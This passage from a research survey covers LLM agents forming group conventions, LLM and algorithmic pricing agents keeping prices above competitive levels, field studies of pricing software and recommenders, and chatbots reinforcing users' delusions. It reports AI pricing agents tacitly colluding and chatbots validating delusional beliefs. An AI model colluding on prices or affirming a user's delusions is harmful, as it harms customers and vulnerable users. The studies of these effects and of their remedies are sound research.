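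The outcome also depends on the number of agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up in *PNAS*, found that some groups even settled on the word that their members individually disfavoured. According to NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen that announced the study, larger groups were more predictable for every model and pair of words. The size at which the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand. Chance probably explains much of the effect of size. If every agent starts by tossing a coin, the share that picks a given word will typically differ from half by 10 percentage points in a group of 24, and by half a point in a group of 10,000. Chance can therefore outweigh a slight bias toward one word in a small group but not in a large one.

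A committed minority can sometimes overturn an established convention. Ashery and colleagues took groups in which everyone used the same letter and added agents that always played the other one. They found no general tipping point for AI agents, since the minority needed to convert the rest ranged from 2% of the group (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. A comparable experiment with people supports a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that began on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

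### The pull of the majority

Players of the naming game meet one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent every other agent's choice. (*Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly different title.) A group started evenly split between two meaningless letters. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it a list of its "friends", each with a random name and a current letter, and asked which letter it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. The researchers kept swapping the two letters at random to cancel out any preference for one of them.

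Let m be the share of the group on the first letter minus the share on the second. For nine of the ten models, the chance that an agent picked the first letter closely followed

P = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If 60% of the group is on the first letter, m is 0.2, and an agent picks that letter with a probability of 55% when β is 0.5, 69% when β is 2 and 83% when β is 4. Near an even split, β is the loop gain, so a small majority tends to disappear when β is below 1 and grows when β is above 1.

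Unanimity is harder to reach in larger groups. Even when all the others agree, an agent picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. A group of N agents therefore has about N·e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when β exceeds ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a critical size beyond which its groups practically never become unanimous. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tried.

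This is a strict standard. With a β of 2, about 98% of a group of 1,000 would settle on one letter, which most people would call agreement in a market or a vote, but the group would still count as having failed to coordinate.

De Marzo and colleagues compare the critical sizes with Dunbar's number, the 200 or so personal relationships that one person can supposedly maintain. The comparison is weak, because maintaining 200 friendships has little in common with reading a list of 200 letters. The headline of AlphaGalileo's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, makes a stronger claim, although the experiment included no people. De Marzo was more careful when he spoke to Öz (2026) for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describing the result as one building block of cooperation and saying it did not prove that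 agents could handle complicated joint work.

The size limit may also arise because agents misread long lists. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis of this experiment, agents recognised a 75–25 majority perfectly however long the list was, but had more trouble with narrow majorities as it grew. If misreading is the cause, adding the two totals to the prompt should remove most of the limit. De Marzo and colleagues found no major drop in accuracy when they asked the models only to count, so they attribute the majority's weaker influence to the social framing of the prompt. However, the models may not count the list when the prompt asks for their opinion.

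### When sellers set prices again and again

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 cents a unit. A thousand customers will each pay up to 36 cents and buy from whoever is cheaper, splitting evenly if the prices match. If both sellers charge 36 cents, each earns $130 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 34.7 cents takes all the customers and earns $247. The rival then has the same reason to cut, and repeated undercutting pushes the price down towards cost. If prices move in steps of 1.3 cents, the only shared prices that are Nash equilibria are 10, 11.3 and 12.6 cents. Economists call this *Bertrand competition*. When the products differ, a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers, and the equilibrium price is further above cost.

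The folk theorem implies that patient sellers who compete repeatedly could sustain almost any price between the competitive price and the monopoly price, the price a single owner of both businesses would charge. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out which price a given kind of program reaches.

The best-known early result comes from programs that use *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that competing programs of this kind consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one program cut its price, the others lowered theirs as punishment, then gradually returned to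 the high price. Researchers have since disputed whether high prices among learning programs reflect real coordination or too little experimentation.

A Q-learning program takes a long time to train, and a competitor can exploit it during that time. Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in a market with two differentiated products, a unit cost of 1, a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. In each of 300 periods, an agent received the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself in the previous period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

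Prices ended up above the Nash level under both prompts tested, with 21 runs for each. They were higher under a prompt that warned against actions that "undermine profitability" than under one that pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Fish and colleagues also restarted finished runs from an earlier point, after replacing an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices rose significantly, so such notes can cause high prices.

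The agents retaliated only mildly against price cuts. Under the prompt that led to higher prices, a lasting cut of 10 cents by one seller led the other to cut its price by about 1 cent in the next period and 2 cents eventually. Under the market's demand formula, a seller who expected this response would raise its price only about a fifth of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Either large cuts draw a harsher response than this average, or something besides retaliation keeps prices up.

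### What the agents can see

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the same language model can produce high or low prices depending on how a seller sets it up. They used the market with the 10-cent product because conventional learning programs usually drive prices down to near cost there. Those programs ended at competitive prices in 25 of the 28 pairings tested, though this took up to ten million periods.

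Bichler and colleagues then let copies of Gemini 3 Flash compete in two forms:

| | Point-price agent | Summary agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Both sellers' prices, and its own results, for each recent period | Average sales and profit at each price it has tried, but not the rival's prices |
| What it answers | One price, every period | A probability for each of 21 prices, every 25 or 50 periods |
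| Customers' share of the gains from trade | 15% | 95% |

The gains from trade are the 26 cents between the product's cost and the most that customers would pay. The shares therefore imply average selling prices of about 32 cents for the point-price agents and 11 cents for the summary agents.

Bichler and colleagues found that what the agents could see clearly affected prices more than the format of their answers did. They changed one feature of the point-price agents at a time, in Fish and colleagues' type of market. When the agents answered with probabilities but still saw all the information, prices stayed at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the gap between prices and the Nash price, and so did replacing the period-by-period history with a summary. The complete summary set-up brought prices to 13% of the way from Nash to monopoly. The sizes of these effects are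 uncertain because each version had only five runs, and results varied widely in the versions that changed the information.

The agents' notes fit this. When agents saw raw histories with the rival's prices, 96–99% of their notes discussed the rival, whichever way they answered. When they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden, only 3–6% did. An agent that sees only its own sales learns mainly that high prices often fail to sell. Bichler and colleagues were able to replace the summary agent with a simple formula that mostly repeats its recent prices, favours recently profitable ones and seldom tries higher ones. On average, the formula's final price was within 2 cents of the agent's.

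Summary agents also did well against conventional learning programs. They earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting the programs while they were still experimenting. So a seller can have good reason to adopt an agent that charges less.

Point-price agents adapted quickly to a rival's response rule. In one run, the rival was a program that raised its price one step after a period with a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period on, the agent matched the program's price exactly, so the two split the customers. The program counted this as a sale and raised its price, and the agent followed. By period 21, both prices had reached the 36-cent ceiling. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, the program's rule would not have produced this climb against every rival. Against a rival that always charged 12.6 cents,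 the program's price would have hovered around that level.

### Holding the price up while a rival undercuts

When Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of agents, one often kept its price high while the other charged slightly less and took the customers, a pattern they call *anchor-and-harvest*. In one run, a point-price agent faced an agent that received summaries, could see its rival's prices, and answered with probabilities in every period. After about 45 unsettled periods, the point-price agent charged 36 cents every time. The other agent matched that price in two thirds of periods and charged one step less in the rest.

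When the undercutter priced below the anchor, it earned $247 and the anchor earned nothing. Over the last 100 periods, the undercutter averaged about $169 a period and the anchor about $87. The anchor still earned far more than it would have in a price war, where even the highest competitive price would have earned it only $13.

When the second agent could no longer see the anchor's prices, it could not undercut them as precisely. It followed the anchor's price up and down, and the anchor sometimes dropped below the second agent's price to win back customers before returning to a high price. The average selling price fell to 26 cents, still more than double the competitive level, and the second agent took 71% of the profit despite having less information.

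Adding sellers did not reliably lower prices. Three-seller markets that mixed the two kinds of agent ended near cost. In a market of three point-price agents, the price averaged 26 cents. In a market of four, the agents repeatedly failed to hold a high price until period 74, then all stayed at the ceiling. Each result comes from a single run of 300 periods, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The results also don't establish that the high prices were equilibria. With four sellers at the ceiling, for example, each earned $65 a period, but any one of them could have earned $247 for one period by cutting its price to 34.7 cents. Bichler and colleagues did not test what would have happened next.

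### Mixing patience, information and models

Real competitors seldom use identical software with identical settings. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such differences bring down high prices. Most of their sellers ran on the open-source model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers prompted "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-sighted" sellers to focus mainly on immediate profit.

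| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger model, one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
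| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience undermine high prices. But the mixed pair's 10% is almost exactly halfway between the results for the two matched pairs, so it could reflect having one patient seller instead of two. The effect of differences in information is harder to explain this way, because both agents had the same goal. Differences in model size left the final price almost unchanged, but the agents took much longer to settle, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

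In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from four companies in markets with four sellers and ran each combination 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from charging monopoly rather than competitive prices, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents earned less than the competitive profit because their average price of 2.62 was so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that many customers bought nothing.

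Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The mixed markets captured an average of 31% of the possible gain, not significantly less than the single-model markets' 40%. Gemini and Claude together reached 92%, more than either alone. The market with one seller per model captured only 2%, which Lee reports as significantly less collusive. The p-value for that result is 0.017 but rises to 0.117 after correcting for the seven mixtures tested, so the result needs repeating. The effect on stability is much clearer. Every combination that included GPT settled on a steady price in at most 5 of 20 runs, while every other combination did so in at least 14.

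The study also supports the anchor-and-harvest pattern with many more runs. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents below it. The seller most responsible for a high price can therefore profit little from it, which would make blame harder to assign. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) likewise found that when models competed on quantity rather than price, pairs from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

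### Strategy, habit and wording

High prices in these experiments do not necessarily result from agents weighing the threat of retaliation. In all of Lee's runs, Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 and Claude agents at exactly 2.50, both well above the monopoly price. They usually lowered their prices during the first 30 periods. After that, they responded to a new undercut by cutting their own price only about a fifth of the time. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the agents settled at their opening price of 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. They described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

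A high opening price followed by reluctance to change explains that price better than collusion does, since no sensible cartel would choose it. This would also help explain why prices stayed so high in Fish and colleagues' market even though retaliation was so mild. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, by contrast, did punish price cuts. Customers pay the same whether collusion or habit keeps prices high, but a habit might disappear with the next version of a model.

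Small changes in prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, using two prompts that differed in one sentence. Under the prompt about not undermining profitability, 76% of runs ended above the Nash price. Under the other prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below the Nash price.

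The markets are also unusually tidy. Costs and demand never change, nobody runs out of stock, and every seller sets its price at the same moment against the same rivals. This closely resembles a textbook exercise, and as Keppo and colleagues point out, language models have read the textbooks. The agents may partly be completing a familiar problem. If so, they could behave differently in a shop with hundreds of products, where no neat table of rival prices arrives each morning. (Evidence from real markets comes from field data on pricing software.)

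Short runs are less of a problem when agents settle early. Lee's pilot runs lasted 300 periods, and those that settled did so by period 200. But if a period is a day, 300 periods cover less than a year, which is too short to see sellers replace their software, change its instructions or go out of business. Cost has also pushed researchers towards cheap models. Lee used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level.

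### Remedies

Garra tested three ways to bring prices down, with seven runs for each remedy and prompt. The first warned the sellers in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second withheld part of the sellers' profits when prices stayed above the Nash level, without telling them why. The last added a third seller whose prices varied at random around the two-seller Nash price. In the table, 0 is each market's Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price.

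| Remedy | Higher-priced prompt | Lower-priced prompt | Runs above Nash, higher-priced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 0.24 | −0.04 | 6 of 7 |
| Withheld profits | 0.08 | −0.09 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0 of 7 |

Warnings against collusion have had mixed results. In Garra's experiments, they lowered prices under one prompt, but not to competitive levels. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues, however, report that agents running on GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid colluding.

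Withholding profits worked better, and took less than 5% of the sellers' profits by the end. But the penalty formula requires the exact Nash and monopoly prices, which Garra could calculate because he knew the demand formula. A regulator would have to estimate both, and a mistake could lead it to punish sellers for ordinary cost increases.

The random seller had the strongest effect, while adding a third patient agent to Keppo and colleagues' markets raised the price from 22% to 36% above the competitive level. The experiments used different models, but the random seller also differs because it doesn't respond to anyone. The other sellers can't deter it with a price war or lead it to raise its price by raising theirs. Part of its effect also comes from ordinary competition, since it takes customers from the other two. It would be awkward as a policy, because somebody would have to run a business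 that sets its prices at random.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of every rival's latest price. This would make it harder for identical agents to keep prices high. Limiting the data would work less well if some sellers collected their rivals' prices themselves, because an agent that could not see its rival's prices still learned from its own sales to follow them upwards.

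## Field data on pricing software and recommender systems

German petrol stations resemble the sellers in the simulated markets. They sell nearly identical products, most have few rivals nearby, and all can see each other's prices. The law requires each station to report any price change within a minute to a government unit, which shares it with price-comparison apps. Economists therefore have a detailed record of how real sellers set prices before and after pricing software arrived.

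### Working out which stations used software

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used this record for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use pricing software, so they looked for signs of it in three features of each station's prices: the number of changes a day, the size of the changes, and the time the station took to react to a rival. For each feature, they tested every week for an abrupt, lasting shift and kept the week with the strongest evidence. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these shifts came within four weeks of each other.

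This rule picked out 3,323 stations, about a fifth of the total. More than half of them shifted in the spring or summer of 2017, around the time when a trade magazine reported that such software had become available. The number of price changes rose from about 6 a day to 9 at stations where that measure shifted, and reaction time fell from 64 minutes to 54 at stations where it shifted.

The inference is reasonable but indirect. The supplier named in the magazine, a2i Systems, told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. A head office that told its stations to change prices more often would produce some of the same patterns.

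Adopters were also not a random sample, since even in 2016 they were in denser areas and had more competitors. A simple comparison that allowed for fixed differences between stations showed almost no effect on margins (price minus tax and wholesale cost). Assad and colleagues argue that selection and misclassified stations both bias this estimate towards zero.

They therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other connection with a station's margin. They chose the share of the same brand's other stations that had already adopted. If a brand trains staff and helps to pay for equipment, a station may adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. When the brand's share was 10 percentage points higher, a station was about 6.5 points more likely to have adopted. The method relates margins only to the part of adoption that the brand's share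 predicts.

By this estimate, software raised the average margin by 0.8 cents a litre, or 9%. A critical review, *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), points out that the effects were statistically significant only when the instrument was used. The result would be wrong if, for instance, brands had introduced software and a policy of higher prices at the same time. But such a policy should have raised margins regardless of what the station next door was doing, and that isn't what happened.

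### One adopter or two

Nearly 1,300 postcodes had exactly two stations. The table shows how margins changed in these markets, compared with an average of 8.4 cents a litre where neither station had adopted pricing software. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Stations with software | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
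| Both | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Both, first six months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| Both, months 7 to 12 | 1.2 | 0.0 to 2.4 |
| Both, after a year | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

Margins rose by 38% in markets where both stations adopted the software, and stayed roughly the same where only one did. With two adopters, pump prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. If each station's software had affected the market separately, two adopters should have had about twice the effect of one, which would still be roughly zero. This is close to a direct test of a joint outcome, because the markets with one adopter show what happens when one station's response rule changes and the other's stays the same.

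The stations' behaviour suggests how the software kept prices up. When both stations in a pair had adopted it, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to answer its rival's price cut with its own within five minutes, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A seller gains little from a price cut that its rival matches within minutes. The station that usually charged more undercut the other on about 10% of days in pairs without the software, but almost never in pairs where both had it.

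The slow rise in margins fits programs that learn by trial and error, as Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did in simulations. The slow rise also counts against the idea that the software was simply bad at competing, because margins would then have started high and fallen as it improved. Better demand forecasts are an unlikely explanation, because they should have helped even stations that had no rival or whose rival set prices by hand.

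Assad and colleagues report that adoption made no significant difference to stations alone in their postcode. But the estimate for these stations was 0.3 cents, with a range from about −0.7 to 1.3 that includes the 0.9 cents found for stations with competitors, so the comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The evidence from pairs of stations is better, although both stations adopted in only about 100 pairs.

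The estimated size of the effect has also varied. Assad gave 28% for such pairs in an early working paper. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, summarise the version that the journal accepted, which used four markers of adoption instead of three. They report almost 40% for markets of two or three stations and 15% for adopters in general. In a 2024 talk advertised by MSI (2024), a marketing research organisation, Ershov put the figure for markets of two or three stations at 30%. The pattern has changed less than the estimates. In the published article, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) find that margins in three-station markets, too, rose only if all three stations adopted.

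Nobody outside the industry knows whether the paired stations bought their software from the same supplier. If they did, one company's program may have set both prices, and that company would have had something like control over the outcome. Plaintiffs made a similar allegation against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, in more than 20 US lawsuits in 2022 and 2023. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out which stations share a supplier.

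*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish data from 2021 to 2023 that record which station used which program and when, so adoption did not have to be inferred. Only a handful of stations used AI. After adopting it, they changed prices far more often, charged relatively more during the afternoon peak, and had somewhat lower margins on average. The lower margins do not necessarily contradict the German result, because with so few AI stations, most of their rivals presumably did not use AI. The closest German comparison is then the pairs with only one adopter, where margins did not rise either. Simpler rule-based programs were common in Sweden, and in local markets with two stations they seemed to react faster to price cuts than people did.

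### Repricing on Amazon

Amazon sellers usually use simpler pricing programs than petrol stations do. They also compete for the Buy Box, which has no equivalent for petrol stations. This panel on Amazon's product pages shows one seller's offer, and about 82% of sales go through it. The cheapest offer often wins the panel, so sellers have a strong reason to undercut one another.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, recorded the sellers and prices of 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They looked for sellers whose prices closely tracked a target, such as the lowest competing price or Amazon's own, and found 543 who were very likely using a program. These sellers won the Buy Box more often than others, even when they weren't the cheapest. Products with such sellers also had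 more volatile prices, but the programs may not have caused the volatility, since sellers have more reason to automate where prices already move a lot. The method misses any program that sets prices without following a rival.

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers switched on a repricing tool. Automation at first lowered these sellers' own prices by 16.93% and market prices by 9.67%.

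Repricing companies then developed a *resetting* strategy to escape the price war. It raises the price at regular intervals to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Suppose two programs undercut each other a cent at a time from $20 down to $15. If both stop there, customers pay $15. If one returns to $20 and the other follows to $19.99, the undercutting starts again and the average price is about $17.50. As with the two booksellers, one program can raise the other's price only because the other's rule follows it.

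In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised both competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If a market's prices fell by the average amount and then rose by 11.4%, they would end up about where they began (0.9033 × 1.114 = 1.006), although the two estimates may not apply to the same products. Musolff's model suggests that prices could rise much further, since the average over a full cycle would be the monopoly price. This is still a forecast, and cycles were rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller who used a repricing tool.

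### When one seller reacts faster than another

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show that a difference in how fast sellers change prices can be enough to produce high prices, even without programs that punish undercutting. Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 120 units a day, minus 10 for every dollar of its own price, plus 8 for every dollar of the other's. If they set prices at the same moment, the equilibrium price is $10 and each earns $1,000 a day.

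Now let one shop set its price once a week while the other can respond at any time. For every dollar that the slow shop adds to its price, the fast one's best reply goes up by 40 cents. The slow shop knows this, so a high price costs it fewer customers than before. It charges $12.35 and the fast shop charges $10.94. They earn about $1,038 and $1,197. Both gain and customers pay more, without a threat or an agreement. (In the earlier example of the two farms, which chose quantities, the one that moved first gained at the other's expense.)

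Prices at five large US online retailers fit part of this account. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown report that some of these retailers updated prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster retailers reacted to the slower ones and charged substantially less. Lower costs at the faster retailers could also explain this observed gap. The claim that everyone's prices are higher than they would otherwise be comes from the model rather than the data.

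*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), which MacKay co-wrote, treats this as a form of harm separate from collusion. The distinction matters because competition law mostly relies on finding communication between firms, which this harm does not require.

Assad and colleagues tested whether a difference in pricing technology between rival fuel stations in Germany raised prices. If it did, a station without pricing software should have earned more after its rival adopted it, but they found no significant change. However, reaction times fell by only about ten minutes, so the difference in speed may have been too small for a good test.

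*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2025) studies a petrol market in which one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices after an antitrust settlement, while the others kept it. Competition weakened and margins rose. Byrne and colleagues attribute this to the firm's inability to match price cuts it can't see, which in effect commits it to its own price. In Bichler and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, prices were lower when pricing agents could no longer see each other's prices. Restricting data may therefore help customers when it applies to every seller but hurt them when it applies to only one.

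The effect also depends on how customers shop. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) examines sellers on Amazon whose programs choose both prices and advertising bids. It finds that greater use of algorithms is associated with lower prices where products are hard for shoppers to compare, and with higher prices where they are easy to compare. A possible reason for the lower prices is that programs can also learn to bid less against each other for advertising, which reduces sellers' costs. Shoppers typically look at only 15 products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. In the same article, Ron Berman, one of the researchers, says advertising matters more for goods such as toothpaste than for electronics.

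Lee calls the evidence that pricing software raises prices in practice "substantial", which is accurate for pairs of German petrol stations. Elsewhere, software has lowered prices at least as clearly as it has raised them.

### How a recommender learns from its own influence

On most platforms, software also decides which products, songs, posts or routes people see. In these systems, known as *recommenders*, the feedback loop has four steps:

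1. The system shows each user a selection.
2. The user chooses something from it.
3. The platform adds the choice to its training data.
4. The platform retrains the system, which makes the next selection.

The second step causes the trouble because a click records a person's preference only among the items the system put on the screen.

Suppose two equally good songs start with one play each. The system recommends each song with a probability equal to its share of plays, and listeners play whatever they get. If the first listener gets song A, it has two plays out of three, and the next listener has a 67% chance of getting it too. The shares settle after many thousands of listeners, but A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The loop gain is exactly 1 because a song's lead in share stays the same on average, so chance differences among the first few listeners have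 a lasting effect. If the system always recommended the leading song, every later listener would get the same song as the first.

One remedy is to give each play less weight the more often the system recommends the song. If A gets 80% of recommendations and B gets 20%, each play of A counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each play of B as 1/0.2 = 5. Both songs then gain one point per listener on average, as two equally good songs should. Ensign and colleagues used similar models in the police simulation mentioned earlier. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, Ensign's group proposed a correction that makes officers less likely to return to a district as the crimes they discover there enter the data.

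### The coevolution programme

Pedreschi and colleagues propose a new field, *coevolution AI*, to study such loops. They say that computer scientists mostly study recommenders in isolation, while researchers who study networks and crowds know little about how recommenders change those networks and crowds. They argue that people have always influenced one another's choices, as when a librarian suggests a book, but that recommenders differ in five ways: they are everywhere, persuade better because they are personal, leave a complete record, can retrain with little human oversight, and connect enormous numbers of people and products.

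Pedreschi and colleagues also argue that better AI alone can't manage the feedback loop, because a few companies own the means of recommendation and the economy rewards individual benefit over collective goods. They call for legal and political intervention alongside new methods.

Pedreschi and colleagues mostly propose a research agenda. The five differences are good reasons to expect recommenders to have large effects, but they do not measure any of the five, and they found only a handful of studies that examine the whole feedback loop.

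### Diversity, concentration and polarisation

Simulations tend to produce the most alarming results. In a theoretical study by Jiang and colleagues, described by Pedreschi and colleagues, a recommender that predicted its users' tastes perfectly made their interests degenerate quickly. Adding randomness to users' choices or enlarging the pool of items slowed this down. Accuracy does harm in the model because the system keeps offering whatever the user already likes most. How fast this happens in real life depends on how quickly people get bored, a rate the modeller has to assume.

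Navigation apps can have a threshold like the one in the experiment with commuters and AI agents. Cornacchia and colleagues found in a traffic simulator that real-time route advice may increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once enough drivers use it. Below that level, too few drivers follow the advice to crowd the roads it recommends.

Evidence from real platforms is more mixed. On a music service, Fleder and colleagues found that people who received recommendations bought more and became more similar to one another in what they bought. Some of that similarity could come simply from buying more. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from the same 100, they will have one in common on average, or 10% of what each bought. If each picks 20, they will have four in common on average, or 20%, even though their tastes haven't changed.

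Cho and colleagues found that YouTube's recommender can contribute to polarisation, but mainly through the user's own preferences. The recommender is therefore part of the feedback loop but not the source of the opinion, and it would be less likely to polarise someone with no strong leaning.

In Twitter's timeline experiment, Huszár and colleagues found that personalisation substantially amplified political messages, and amplified those from the mainstream right more than those from the left. This is good evidence about what people saw, but it does not show that anyone's opinions changed or that the two sides moved further apart.

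### One person's feed and everybody's

Some of these disagreements are about words. Pappalardo and colleagues note that researchers use at least twelve definitions of polarisation and often treat *filter bubble* and *echo chamber* as the same thing. They use *filter bubble* for an individual whose feed conforms to what they already like or believe, and *echo chamber* for a group whose members reinforce one another.

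The level of analysis can even reverse a result. Suppose that 100 listeners each play only one artist, and no two play the same one. A recommender then leads them all to divide their time equally between their old favourite and the same four stars. A study of individuals would correctly find that diversity had risen fivefold, because every listener now hears five artists instead of one. A study of the whole platform would find, also correctly, that four artists had captured 80% of all plays, and that any two listeners now shared four of their five artists, when before they had shared none.

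The reverse can also happen. A system that gives jazz fans only jazz and metal fans only metal narrows what each person hears, while attention across the platform stays widely spread. A finding about "diversity" therefore means little without knowing whether the researchers measured the number of artists per listener, the kinds of listener per artist, or the spread of plays across the platform.

Experiments are least informative about the platform as a whole. If a company changes the feed for 1% of its users, the other 99% still decide which songs become hits, and the system still trains mostly on their choices. The test users have almost no effect on either, so the experiment measures how a different feed affects one person while everyone else's stays the same. A simulation can include the full feedback loop, but it has to assume how people behave. A platform could study the full loop with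 real people by combining cluster randomisation with separate training data for each cluster, which would also limit interference.

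## Chat logs and case reports of people and chatbots

Researchers cannot ethically induce delusions, so they study people who have already had them while using a chatbot. Some of these people have donated their chat logs, which, unlike most data from recommender systems, contain every message from both sides in order.

### Two explanations for the same conversations

A *delusion* is a belief that does not change despite conflicting evidence. In a rare condition called *folie à deux*, two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and a chatbot can do something similar. The user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user becomes surer and says so. Because the chatbot adapts its replies to the whole conversation, it then validates the suspicion more strongly.

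Dohnány and colleagues attribute the chatbot's part in this to its training on human ratings and its tendency to play whatever role the conversation suggests. Raters tend to favour replies that agree with them. Users also contribute, because people look for support for what they already believe and tend to treat a fluent chatbot as a person. People with psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, may also reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Isolated people are at greater risk because they may use chatbots more and have fewer friends to contradict them.

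To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 ten-turn conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six personas, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. This is evidence that the model adapts to a paranoid user, but only weak evidence of how real people adapt to a chatbot.

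On the rival view, a chatbot only affects the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Technology has featured in delusions for at least a century. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, discuss the possibility that chatbots' role is "more coincidental than causal" and that some of the alarm is a moral panic.

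A chatbot's replies may change what the user believes next, or they may only echo what the user already believes. A log full of agreement doesn't show which happened, because the chatbot would agree in either case.

### Four paths of influence

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, by Ashish Mehta and colleagues, tests this with 390,447 messages from 19 people. The participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel harmed by chatbots, and through media contacts. Ten mostly used GPT-4o, one used GPT-5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. Moore and colleagues, who studied the same participants, counted 4,761 conversations with a median length of 14 messages.

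A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if the message expressed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible. Jokes and fiction did not count. The model gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages.

The researchers compared the model's labels for a sample of messages with the majority view of three human raters. About a third of the user messages that the model labelled delusional were not, and it missed a fifth of the delusional ones. For chatbot messages, a quarter of the positive labels were wrong, and the model missed 18% of the true positives. If these error rates held throughout the logs, the true shares would be about 13% for user messages and 26% for chatbot messages. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

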